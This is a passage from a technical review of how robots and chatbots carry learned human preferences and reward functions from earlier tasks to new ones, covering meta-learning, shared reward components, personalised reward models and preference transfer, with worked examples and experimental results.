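- the networks can represent the average reward, and training finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss;
- the labelled states cover every state that the robot could reach;
- rewards vary continuously with the state, and totals are bounded;
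- each new person's behaviour and reward come from the same distribution as the training data.

The proof requires no theory of how people behave, but it does require training data that represent them. If nobody in the training data has a stiff shoulder, the network has no examples from which to learn that someone who leaves the plates on the top shelf may be unable to reach them. Training also requires knowing the true rewards of the people in the data, which Schwarzer and colleagues took from a simulator.

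The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. In one job, an arm had to pick up an object and move it to a destination, but the recordings showed the arm only reaching towards the destination. Policies trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, while those trained on the true reward closed 90 per cent and ordinary imitation closed none. In other tests, the recordings showed an arm circling around the wrong place. The method still closed 93 per cent of the distance in a reaching job and 78 per cent in the pick-and-place job. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, these figures fell to 50 and 2 per cent.

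Most failures came from unlabelled states, where the network sometimes predicted falsely high rewards and the policy pursued them. Agents had behaved similarly in the small two-room environment that McKinney and colleagues studied.

### Recognising the task and finding the way back

Meta-IRL usually also needs the environments of all the training tasks, because its policies have to practise in them. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that recordings of other jobs are much easier to get than the kitchens in which people made them. Their robot has demonstrations of related tasks and a few of the new task, but can practise only in the new task. They split its reward in two:

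reward = d(s, a) + λ [ p(s) − p(s′) ]

The first part, d, is a discriminator that uses a demonstration of the task to estimate whether an expert would take a given action in a given state. Its positive training examples pair a demonstration with an expert's action from the same task, and its negative examples use actions from experts in other tasks and from the robot's own practice.

The second part guides a robot that has strayed from expert behaviour. The function p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training raises p on the states the robot visits, while requiring that p be 0 in expert states and fall by at most ζ per step. The shortest path to an expert state therefore limits how high p can rise. With the paper's values of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, each step back towards the expert states earns 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A robot that wanders off and returns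 gains nothing overall, as with potential shaping.

Liu and Zhang tested the method on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. In the arm tasks, the positions of the objects, the table and the arm varied between attempts. The method learned each new task from between 2 and 25 demonstrations, plus 200 demonstrations of each of three or ten other tasks. It succeeded in 81.2 per cent of attempts on average. Liu and Zhang compared it with nine other methods, and its average lead over the best of these on each task was 24.7 percentage points. None of the nine was best on every task, so this is a harder comparison than with any single method. The strongest of them overall averaged 40.7 per cent. The lead was 47 points in opening a door but only 6 in locking one, where the results varied too much to be sure of any difference. In the maze, one of the other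 methods did slightly better.

Removing the recordings of other tasks usually lowered performance to about the level achieved with only the second part of the reward. A few other tasks seemed to be enough. In block stacking, performance improved when the number of other tasks rose from two to four, but hardly changed between four and eight. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method no longer had a clear advantage over simpler ones.

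The robot still practised for millions of steps, which would be hard to arrange in a real kitchen. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, because it develops together with the robot's behaviour. By the standard of McKinney and colleagues, the method has therefore learned a policy.

### Tasks unlike the training tasks

All these methods rely on the new task resembling the training tasks, and most of the tests used similar tasks. Yu and colleagues changed the target or direction, and Schwarzer and colleagues changed the position of the goal. Xu and colleagues made a larger change by using new objects and houses, and meta-learning still helped. Liu and Zhang used different jobs, but the recordings for opening a drawer or a door could include closing one.

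There is some evidence of what happens on tasks less like the training tasks. When Liu and Zhang ran PEMIRL on their nine tasks, it succeeded in only 11 per cent of attempts, even though it could practise in the training tasks' environments. They attribute this to their fixed budget, which allowed less practice than meta-training needs, so the result does not show how well PEMIRL would do with more.

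Hejna and Sadigh saw a clearer case when a person taught the arm to close a door. PEBBLE made some progress from 100 comparisons, probably because the arm can slam into the door. The meta-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, a behavior learned from other tasks that this one did not require. They expect training from scratch to do better on a task very different from the earlier ones, but did not test one.

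A robot that has trained only on chores would start the prescribed stretches with an estimated cost of 3 minutes per reach, but the woman's cost during the stretches is −2. After one observation of −2, the adapted estimate is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 3 = 2 minutes, so the robot still discourages an exercise that she wants to do. A robot without the earlier training would have the right sign after that one observation. If the adapting robot weighs new observations as the hierarchical model does, it needs more than six before its estimate falls below zero.

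Training on a wider range of tasks would help if the tasks included stretches, or people with stiff shoulders. Some personalised reward models for chatbots extend meta-learning this way by treating each user as a task. The robot could also keep a reward fitted from scratch as a candidate, as in Choi and Kim's method, but with only a few examples it can easily pick the wrong candidate.

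## Building every reward from a shared set of components

A meta-trained network stores what its training tasks have in common in thousands of parameters, where it is hard to inspect. A factor model instead uses a short list of components, and builds the reward for every task from them:

rᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ₁ φ₁(s, a) + … + wᵢₖ φₖ(s, a)

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the components, which all tasks share, and wᵢ₁ to wᵢₖ are the weights for task i. Abbeel and Ng's reward has the same form, but a designer has to supply the features. In a factor model, the robot learns the components from earlier tasks, so a new task adds only k unknown weights.

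A shared set of components handles the prescribed stretches better than a prior centred on the chores. If one component counts high reaches, its weight can be −3 in cooking and +2 in stretching, and neither weight affects the estimate of the other. The robot can reuse the fact that high reaches matter to the woman, but it still has to learn how much they matter in the new task and whether she wants more or fewer of them.

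### Fewer numbers and filled gaps

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and 10,000 combinations of state and action. Learning each task's reward separately requires estimating 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million numbers. With five shared components, there are 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 numbers for the components and 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 weights, or 55,000 in all.

One can picture the rewards as a table with a row for each task and a column for each combination of state and action. The rank of the table is the smallest number of components that can produce it. If the rank is low, the robot can fill in entries it has never observed. Suppose that in laundry, the woman would wait 2 minutes to avoid reaching up for something light and 4 minutes to avoid reaching up for something heavy. In cooking, the robot knows only that she would wait 3 minutes for something light:

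| | Light object | Heavy object |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2 | 4 |
| Cooking | 3 | ? |

In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row. The cooking row would then be 1.5 times the laundry row, so the missing entry would be 6. If a heavy object instead added 2 minutes to every chore, the entry would be 5, and in a table of rank two it could be any number.

Different sets of components can produce the same rewards. Doubling a component and halving its weights leaves every reward unchanged, and so does replacing two components with suitable mixtures of them and adjusting the weights to match. A learned component therefore may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a sore shoulder.

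### Updating the components as tasks arrive

A household robot learns its tasks one at a time, over years. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a factor model for this situation. One of their examples is a robot that learns to load the dishwasher and later to set the table, which involves much of the same crockery. Each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the method writes the feature weights of task t as Ls, where the columns of L are the shared components and s lists the task's weights on them. When a new task arrives, the method goes through three steps:

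1. Infer the task's feature weights from its own demonstrations, by ordinary IRL. Call the result α, and record how precisely the demonstrations determine each part of it.
2. Choose s so that Ls comes close to α, especially where α is precise. A penalty keeps most entries of s at zero, so that each task uses few components.
3. Adjust L to fit the α of every task so far.

For example, suppose there is one component, with −3 for a high reach and −1 for a minute. In a new chore, single-task IRL gives −5 for a reach and −1 for a minute, but the reach weight is very uncertain because the woman hardly ever had to reach. If an error in the minute weight counts 100 times as much as an error in the reach weight, and we ignore the penalty, the best scale s is about 1.06. This gives −3.2 for a reach and −1.06 for a minute. The more certain minute weight mostly determines s, so the reach weight moves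 from −5 to near the component's value of −3.

The robot doesn't have to keep its old demonstrations, because α and its precision summarise them. The time per new task also doesn't grow with the number of earlier tasks. In a simulated grid world where objects of different colours attracted or repelled the agent, the method took 17.1 seconds per task. Single-task IRL took 16.6 seconds, and a stronger single-task method took 1,008 seconds.

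Mendez and colleagues created 100 tasks in this grid world by varying which colours were good or bad, and another 100 in a driving simulator, where each task was a driver with different lane and speed preferences. Once it had learned the components from enough tasks, the method recovered rewards more accurately than single-task IRL with the same demonstrations. The test covered all 100 tasks, including those not used to learn the components. In the grid world, some components represented the area around objects of one or two colours.

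Earlier tasks usually improved too. Their rewards depend on L, so updating L changes them even if nobody demonstrates those tasks again. Watching the woman set the table could therefore improve what the robot had learned about the dishwasher. But some of the earliest tasks got worse, because their weights s still fitted an old version of L. Repeating step 2 for an old task before performing it reduced this negative transfer and made the improvements larger. With this extra step, which takes almost no time, the method also beat the slower single-task method.

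The designer still has to choose the number of components. The method also depends on single-task IRL in step 1, so the robot needs enough demonstrations of each new task to make a rough estimate of its reward from those demonstrations alone.

### Learning components before any demonstration

Because demonstrations take up people's time, *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) learns the components by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its method, BASIS, first trains an agent on several tasks with known rewards in one environment. One network learns components φ that can be weighted and summed to reproduce each task's reward. A second network learns successor features ψ, the discounted totals of each component that the agent can expect after a given action, much like the feature expectations of Abbeel and Ng. The same weights w then give both the reward, w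 · φ, and the long-run value of an action, w · ψ.

When someone demonstrates a new task, the weights start at their average over the practice tasks. The method adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. If the components suit the new task, most of the change is in w, which has only a few entries.

In one test, the agent practised picking one kind of fruit at a time. The demonstrator then picked 80 per cent red fruit and 20 per cent orange, a mixture the agent had never practised. BASIS did better than the best of three other methods with less than a third as many demonstrations. After 10,000 demonstrations, though, its total reward was still only 25, compared with the expert's 40. In a driving simulator, BASIS predicted the demonstrator's reward more accurately after a single demonstration than the other methods ever did. It kept to the demonstrator's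 preferred left lane 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the next best method.

A version with successor features but no practice matched or beat the three other methods in the fruit and motorway tests, so practice was not always the main reason for this success. This version did badly only in the harder roundabout test.

Abdulhai and colleagues point out that someone has to design practice tasks that are relevant to the later demonstrations. The new tasks in their tests recombined fruits, lanes, speeds and distances from the practice tasks. An engineer who rewards a simulated robot for clean plates and tidy shelves has no particular reason to reward it for sparing someone's shoulder, so the components may leave out that preference.

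### Many people in one environment

Tran and colleagues treat each person, such as a commuter, as a separate task. They assume that people's policies share components, rather than their rewards. They describe each policy by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of a fixed reference action. Each person's log-odds are a weighted sum of k shared patterns.

One reason to look for shared patterns in people's choices rather than in their rewards is that choices are observable and rewards are not, so researchers can check in the data whether a few patterns are enough. The other reason is that computing the rewards is faster. Many rewards fit the same policy, but a further condition can single out one, which is then a linear function of the logarithm of the policy, plus a constant. Researchers can therefore convert the few patterns into rewards instead of converting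 each person's policy. However, rewards with few components don't guarantee policies with few patterns. Planning is not linear, so people whose rewards combine only four features may have policies that need more than four patterns.

The further condition in the experiments was that the rewards of the available actions average zero in every state. In the two-room house, this condition selects the reward under which the woman is indifferent to everything, even if she likes getting up and leaving the kitchen. Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards in the same way before comparing them with the learned ones, so their accuracy figures don't show what happens when the condition is false.

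The method has two stages:

1. Fit the patterns and everyone's weights together, to make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large values keeps the number of patterns that matter small.
2. Work out the long-run consequences of each pattern to turn it into a component of reward, then combine these components using each person's weights.

Tran and colleagues run the slow second stage once for each pattern, instead of once for each person, by skipping a rescaling step. That step adjusts each person's log-odds so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because the rescaling is not a weighted sum of the patterns, including it would require a separate calculation for every person. In 12 comparisons, the shortcut was more accurate than the exact method in five, less accurate in five, and not clearly different in two. Their theoretical guarantees apply only to the exact method.

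### Who has to visit which states

A commuter doesn't have to visit every station, as long as the recordings reveal every error that the shared patterns allow. At a minimum, the people who pass through each station must differ enough to tell the patterns there apart, and each person must visit enough kinds of station to reveal their weights on all the patterns.

Suppose there are two patterns, one for hurry and one for dislike of crowds. At one station, the log-odds of taking a crowded express over a slow, empty train are *a* times a person's weight on the first pattern plus *b* times their weight on the second. Two commuters with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) have log-odds of 1 and 2. Both observations imply only that *a* + *b* = 1, and data from more commuters whose two weights are equal would not determine *a* and *b* separately. A third commuter, with weights (2, 1), has log-odds of 4, which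 gives *a* = 3 and *b* = −2. For someone with weights (1, 2) who has never used the station, the log-odds are then 3 − 4 = −1, so the probability of taking the express is 27 per cent.

To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted recordings of the people who did most to reveal one pattern in certain states. For comparison, they deleted the same number of recordings without targeting these people. The error grew as they deleted more of the targeted recordings, and the extra error was mostly in the pattern those people had revealed. Since the number of recordings was the same in both cases, a lack of variety had caused the extra error.

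Another test measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that a person had never visited but others had. The figures below are for 128 simulated people, each with 500 recorded decisions.

| Method | Driving | Four rooms | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Four clusters of people | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Separate reward for each person | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

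With 100 decisions per person, the correlation for driving was 0.84 with shared patterns and −0.10 with separate rewards. After 10,000 decisions, separate rewards had nearly caught up in driving, but not in the other two environments. The 13-fold gain in speed over separate rewards was in driving; the gains in the other two were about 6-fold and 4-fold.

To test transfer to a changed environment, Tran and colleagues made the recommender show each user less of their favourite genre, which pushed users into states they had rarely been in. With shared patterns, performance did not depend on how much time a user spent in unfamiliar states. With separate rewards, each additional 10 per cent of time in such states lowered performance by about 17 percentage points. They ran this test only on recommendations, because realistic changes to the other two environments produced too few unfamiliar states.

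Newcomers can use the existing patterns and need only their own weights. Learning the patterns from 128 people instead of 8 raised the correlation for newcomers by about 0.15. Using too few patterns made the results gradually worse, but using too many did little harm.

All the people were simulated, and their true rewards were weighted sums of four features, which suits the method. The columns of the method's table are also states, and one woman's stretching and cooking have no states in common. Mendez and colleagues instead use features as columns, such as minutes and high reaches, which occur in both tasks.

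### Personalised reward models for chatbots

Language models make it easier to share columns, because a reward model can score any answer to any prompt. Here each user takes the place of a task. The reward for user u, prompt x and answer y is

r(u, x, y) = w(u) · φ(x, y)

where a network computes the components φ and w(u) lists the user's weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, obtain the components by adding one layer to an existing reward model. They fit this layer and the weights of many users to preference comparisons, then freeze the layer and fit only the weights for each new user. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A user who dislikes what one component rewards therefore needs another component that rewards the opposite.

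Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow negative weights and choose the questions for each new user. Their method, PReF, asks users to compare the pair of answers for which their preference is most uncertain, given their earlier choices. It did as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones. A language model simulating the user preferred the personalised answers to ordinary ones 77 per cent of the time after 5 questions and 85 per cent after 20.

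In a small study, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The method learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is encouraging, especially since the components came from simulated users. But some of the gain could come from style changes that most people like, rather than from fitting the weights to each volunteer.

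Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with telling the chatbot what one wants. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, in which participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot. Answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary answers 62 per cent of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77 per cent of the time after five comparisons. The judges were again language models, so this is weaker evidence than the volunteers' choices.

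### How much the components help

Two later papers retested the method of Bose and colleagues. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues add meta-learning. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, trains the starting weights so that a small adjustment suits a new user, and gives extra influence to users whose preferences are hard to learn.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, account for uncertainty about a user's preferences. Their encoder turns a new user's comparisons into a probability distribution over preferences, which is wide if the comparisons are few or inconsistent. Each component also has a distribution, and its weight for the user depends on how close the two distributions are. During training, the method also moves a prediction towards 50 per cent when the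 components disagree. Suppose one component scores an answer 3 points above the alternative, and another with equal weight scores it 1 point below. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73 per cent chance that the user prefers the answer. The correction lowers this to 65 per cent.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted new users' choices. TL;DR consists of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and PRISM is the conversation dataset.

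| Dataset | Tested by | One pooled reward | Method of Bose and colleagues | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | – |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |

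Bose and colleagues found that their method beat a pooled reward by 10 points on PRISM, but in both later tests it did slightly worse than the pooled reward. It is unclear why. On TL;DR, its advantage shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. The newer methods beat the pooled reward in every test, but only by 0.7 to 2 points.

The amount of data per person probably limits all of these methods. In tests by Bose and colleagues, each new user supplied 50 comparisons on TL;DR but an average of fewer than four on PRISM. Cai and colleagues found that, with so few comparisons, two components did slightly better than one, and more than two brought no noticeable gain. On PRISM, the method of Lee and colleagues had its largest lead over the best rival, 1.9 points, when a new user had supplied only one comparison.

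Gains were larger for simulated users whose true preferences were mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is what a factor model assumes. When these users differed most from one another, Lee and colleagues' method predicted 95.1 per cent of new users' choices correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for a pooled reward. In the same test, PReF predicted 94.4 per cent of its training users' choices correctly but only 81.1 per cent of new users' choices. Estimating a new user's weights badly can therefore be worse than not personalising.

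### From one kind of request to another

Transferring one person's preferences across tasks requires that weights learned on one kind of request hold on another. All four methods use the same weights for a user on every prompt, but the components depend on the prompt, so the same weights can favor different qualities in different tasks. Suppose the woman likes short recipes and long explanations of her exercises. If many users share this pattern, one component can reward brevity in recipes and detail in medical answers. But if people's tastes in recipes are unrelated to their tastes in medical answers, the model needs separate components for the two, and her comparisons of recipes provide no information about her weight on the medical one.

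The accuracy figures above are weak evidence on whether a person's weights carry over from one subject to another, because the test prompts came from the same collections as the comparisons that set the weights. On TL;DR, a worker's weights came from their judgments of some summaries and were tested on their judgments of others. The simulated users were built to have the same weights for every prompt. PRISM covers more varied conversations, but an average over all of them can't show whether the weights carried over. A direct test would fit a user's weights to comparisons of recipes, for example, and then predict the same user's choices between medical explanations. Lee and colleagues suggest personalisation that adapts to the query as future work.

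### A component that no earlier task needed

A factor model fails when a new task depends on something that none of its components represents. Suppose the woman takes up gardening, and kneeling hurts her. She can weed a bed in 20 minutes on her knees or in 30 minutes with a long-handled hoe, and she picks the hoe. If the robot's only components are minutes spent and high reaches, it can explain her choice only by giving minutes a positive weight, as if she enjoyed long jobs. Watching her weed more often would make the robot more confident in that weight, and it might then suggest the slowest way to do everything in the garden.

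If the weight on minutes cannot be positive, the robot cannot explain her choice and treats it as a mistake. That is less harmful, but the robot still doesn't learn about kneeling.

The robot can look for a missing component by fitting a reward to the new task alone and measuring how far that reward is from the nearest combination of existing components. If the gap is too large to be noise, the robot needs another component. Mendez and colleagues' method already computes both the separate reward and the nearest combination, and it keeps adjusting its components as tasks arrive. But the designer fixes the number of components, so adjusting them to account for kneeling may make them less accurate for other chores. The check also works only if some feature records kneeling.

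Even when the robot discovers that it needs a new component, no earlier task can help it learn one, so it has to learn everything about kneeling from scratch.

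## Carrying preferences to a task with no feedback

Most of the methods described so far need at least a few demonstrations or comparisons from each new task. The exceptions, such as the common-sense reward of Glazer and colleagues, need someone to write the new task's goal as a reward. Suppose the woman wants help with the laundry for the first time and has not shown or told the robot anything about it. The robot can use what it knows from other tasks only if something links them to this one. A designer can supply the link by choosing features that occur in both, the robot can look for it in recordings, or a language model can supply it from general knowledge.

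### A practice task with shared features

Assembly workers prefer to do the steps of a job in different orders, and a robot that can predict a worker's order can fetch the right tool in time. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues tried to learn this order from a short practice task. Nineteen graduate students assembled a simple object for practice, which took 6 steps and about 4 minutes. They also assembled a model aeroplane, which took 17 steps and about 9 minutes. The researchers used each student's choices in the practice task to predict the next step in building the aeroplane.

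The reward is a weighted sum of six features that apply to any assembly job. Two record whether a step uses the same part or the same tool as the step before. The other four record whether the person does physically or mentally demanding steps early or late. For example, the feature for leaving hard work until late multiplies the effort of each step by the fraction of the job already done and adds the results. Suppose a person must do one step with effort 1 and another with effort 5, one when the job is 20 per cent complete and the other when it is 80 per cent complete. Doing the hard step last gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2, and doing it first gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A person with a positive weight on this feature leaves the hard step until last. IRL finds the weights from the practice task, and the method applies them unchanged to the aeroplane.

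The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for picking at random among the possible steps. However, the same features with random weights reached 82.8 per cent, so the learned weights added only 3.8 percentage points. They helped most at the first step, where the students had three options. The method predicted that step correctly for 11 of the 19 students, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Nemlekar and colleagues did not try weights learned from other students, so the gain may come from preferences that most students shared.

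Some of the errors came from coincidences in the practice task. One student left physically demanding steps until last in both tasks. The last steps of the practice task also happened to need more concentration, so the method inferred that the student preferred to leave mental effort until late, and it mispredicted the start of the aeroplane task. Another student seems to have left the propellers until late for fear of breaking them, which the method could not account for because no feature recorded fragility.

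The designer links the two tasks here by choosing the features, but the students also helped by trying every step of both tasks beforehand and rating its physical and mental effort. Likewise, a household robot would need to know how much hanging up a wet towel strains the woman's shoulder before it could apply a weight on strain.

### Matching recordings from different tasks

If no designer has chosen shared features, the robot can search for a correspondence in the data. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, start with a few recordings of an old task, comparisons between those recordings, and recordings of a new task without any comparisons. They match the two sets by optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing up two collections at the lowest total cost. Recordings of different tasks may be hard to compare directly, so the cost depends on distances within each task. Two recordings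 that are far apart in the old task should have matches that are far apart in the new one. The method minimises

Σ | d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(yⱼ, yⱼ′) |² Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′

where the x's are old recordings, the y's are new ones, d is the distance between two recordings of the same task, and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between xᵢ and yⱼ. To compare two new recordings, the method averages the answers people gave about the matching old pairs, with more weight on stronger matches.

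Suppose the robot has four recordings of setting the table. Two are good and differ by 1, two are clumsy and differ by 3, and each good one differs from each clumsy one by 5. If four recordings of hanging up laundry show the same pattern, the match is perfect, and the robot concludes that the two most similar recordings are the good ones. But the formula doesn't take into account the purpose of laundry. If there are many good ways to hang a shirt, while every clumsy attempt drops it in the same place, the two most similar recordings are the clumsy ones, and the robot labels them good and the good ones clumsy.

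Liu and colleagues tested ten pairs of simulated robot-arm tasks, for example using comparisons about pressing a button to learn to open a window. They used only four recordings of each old task, two good and two random. On average, 74.9 per cent of the transferred answers were correct, ranging from 63 to 87 per cent, and accuracy tended to be higher when the tasks were more alike. Because so many of the transferred answers were wrong, the reward model also learned how uncertain each reward was. Policies trained on its rewards succeeded in 78.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 83.8 per cent for policies trained with a standard reward model that had correct answers for the new task.

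The new tasks relied on more feedback than these figures suggest. In eight of the ten tests, the recordings of the new task came from an agent that had learned that task using 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons. The data therefore already contained good behaviour, and the transferred answers were needed only to identify it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, avoid this by letting the robot practise the new task and compare its own attempts. The old and new tasks can also involve different robots. A small network for each task converts that task's states and actions into a common format, and a shared network summarises each recording as a list of numbers z. The method then matches comparisons across the two tasks, rather than single recordings, and represents each comparison by the difference z_A − z_B. For example, a comparison between a direct and a roundabout way of picking up a shirt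 might match one between a direct and a roundabout way of fetching a plate.

The method weights each resulting answer by the share of the matched old comparisons that agree on it, multiplied by exp(−e/ē), which measures how familiar the new comparison is. Here e is the error when a network trained on old comparisons compresses and reconstructs the new one, and ē is the average error on the old ones. If 80 per cent agree and the error is average, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. With the same agreement but twice the average error, the weight falls to 0.11.

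People supplied 100 comparisons for each old task, and most tests used two or three old tasks. Wang and colleagues found that PrefO2O did better than PEARL on all eight new tasks in simulation and about as well as a method given correct answers for the new task. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method did poorly even with 100 answers about the new task, probably because it had a few hundred earlier comparisons instead of 1.5 million. When the old tasks used a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 points. On a real arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for PEARL, and put an object in a container in 6 of 10, compared with 1 for PEARL.

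In both papers, the main measure of success was whether the robot could do the new task. Wang and colleagues also found that, in their compressed representation, better behaviour differed from worse mostly in progress towards the object and directness of movement, and less in smoothness. Nearly everyone wants these things from a robot. Neither study tested preferences on which people disagree, such as whether plates belong on the top shelf, so they provide little evidence about whether an individual's distinctive preferences transfer.

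### Recognising a preference in new demonstrations

Demonstrations of a new task may be available even if nobody has noted which preferences they show. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, teach a robot to label them itself. Their preferences are named ways of doing a job, such as gripping an object low or high. The method has three steps:

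1. On old tasks with labelled demonstrations, train one network both to carry out a stated preference and to recognise which preference a recording shows.
2. Freeze the recogniser and use it to label the demonstrations of the new task.
3. Train a copy of the policy on those demonstrations, adding the label to each instruction.

The simulated tests covered five preferences with two options each, including grip height, distance from obstacles and where to put an object down. The recogniser labelled 96.4 per cent of the new demonstrations correctly. A general vision-language model labelled 51.8 per cent correctly, about the same as guessing, but it had not trained on the old tasks and lacked the recogniser's data on the arm's position.

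The table shows why the labels matter. All the policies had learned both preferences on old tasks, and each new task had 100 demonstrations, half for each option. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| Training on the new task | Task done: placement | Task done: grip height | Preference followed: placement | Preference followed: grip height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 85 | 80 | 88 |
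| Demonstrations without labels | 69 | 95 | 52 | 50 |
| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 66 | 92 | 50 | 55 |
| Demonstrations with the recogniser's labels | 86 | 95 | 83 | 90 |
| Demonstrations with correct labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Without labels, the demonstrations pair the same instruction with both ways of doing the task, and the policy stops responding to the preference. Over all five preferences, the method followed the user's request in 83.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 59.4 per cent for a policy with the same amount of training but no recogniser. The two policies completed the task about equally often. Hong, Peng and colleagues also transferred preferences between quite different tasks on a real arm, from carrying an object around an obstacle to pushing a bowl past one, and from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 attempts, compared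 with 21 without the recogniser.

The designer supplies the list of preferences and the labelled old tasks, and the recogniser has to find the same options in the new demonstrations, which it can do only if both options occur there. The method also leaves the choice to the user every time. It can teach a robot what "use the low shelf" means for laundry, but the woman still has to say she wants the low shelf, or the robot has to assume that her kitchen choice applies to laundry too.

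### Reasons for a choice

A comparison shows what a person chose but not why. Suppose the woman always prefers recordings in which the robot puts plates on the low shelf, and those plates all happen to be blue. Her choices would fit equally well if she liked low shelves or if she liked blue plates, but only the shelf preference would help with laundry. If she adds "because I can reach them", she removes the ambiguity. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that learns from reasons like this.

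A language model that stays fixed during training turns the description of the task into a list of numbers θ and the reason into a list ψ. A trained network turns each recording into a list φ, and the recording's reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ( φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖² ) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

For example, suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (2, 1). If the recording with the low shelf has φ = (3, 1), its reward is 6 from the reason and 1 from the remainder. If the recording with the high shelf has φ = (1, 4), its reward is 2 from the reason and 4 from the remainder. The totals are 7 and 6, so the reward already ranks the low shelf first. But the remainder, which might represent the colour of the plates, is 3 higher for the high shelf. Training adjusts the network so that the reason's part predicts the choice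 by itself. The strict version of the method also pushes the two remainders towards equal rewards, while a looser version only requires the reason's part to make the larger difference.

The same formula explains how a reason can count in a new task. The reward from the reason is

(φ · ψ) × (ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²

The network learns φ · ψ, which measures how well a recording fits the reason, from every task in which people gave that reason. But ψ · θ, which sets how much the reason counts in a particular task, depends only on how the language model represents the two phrases. The person therefore doesn't have to give feedback on the new task, but can't directly control this weight either. If the weight makes "keeps my arm low" count in favour of a recording in both laundry and the prescribed stretches, this part of the reward will discourage the stretches.

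Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on three Meta-World tasks: pushing an object to a target, pushing it there past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. Each task had 2,000 comparisons with reasons. The new task was to pick up and place an object without a wall. On this task, the strict version predicted 66.3 per cent of comparisons correctly and the looser version 62.7 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for a model trained without reasons. Adding the reasons as a second thing to predict, without splitting φ, gave 55.3 per cent. ReCouPLe's accuracy was modest, but no method exceeded 65.7 per cent even on the pick-and-place task used in training.

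In another test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task. After the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained without reasons on images of four tasks judged 53 to 87 per cent of comparisons correctly, depending on the task. The strict version of ReCouPLe judged at least 96 per cent correctly. People need not explain every choice. In a version of one cube task without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was 78 per cent accurate after the swap, compared with 54 per cent for a model trained on that task without any reasons. But all the reasons came from simulations with known rewards. Real people may give vague reasons, or may not know why they prefer something.

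### Inferring preferences from edits

Instead of using words to train a reward, a system can store the preference itself as a sentence and give it to a language model. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, designed CIPHER, which infers such sentences from the changes a person makes to drafts. For each new document, it goes through these steps:

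1. Find the most similar past documents and combine the preferences stored with them into one description.
2. Write a draft using this description.
3. If the user changes almost nothing, store the description with the new document. Otherwise, have the language model infer a preference that would explain the edits, and store that.

They tested CIPHER on two tasks, writing summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each. GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and emojis for research abstracts. The best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by about 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails.

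Two simpler methods used one description for all documents. Compared with learning nothing, they reduced editing for emails but increased it for summaries by 20 and 35 per cent. A single description has the same problem as a pooled reward, and writing the preference in words doesn't solve it.

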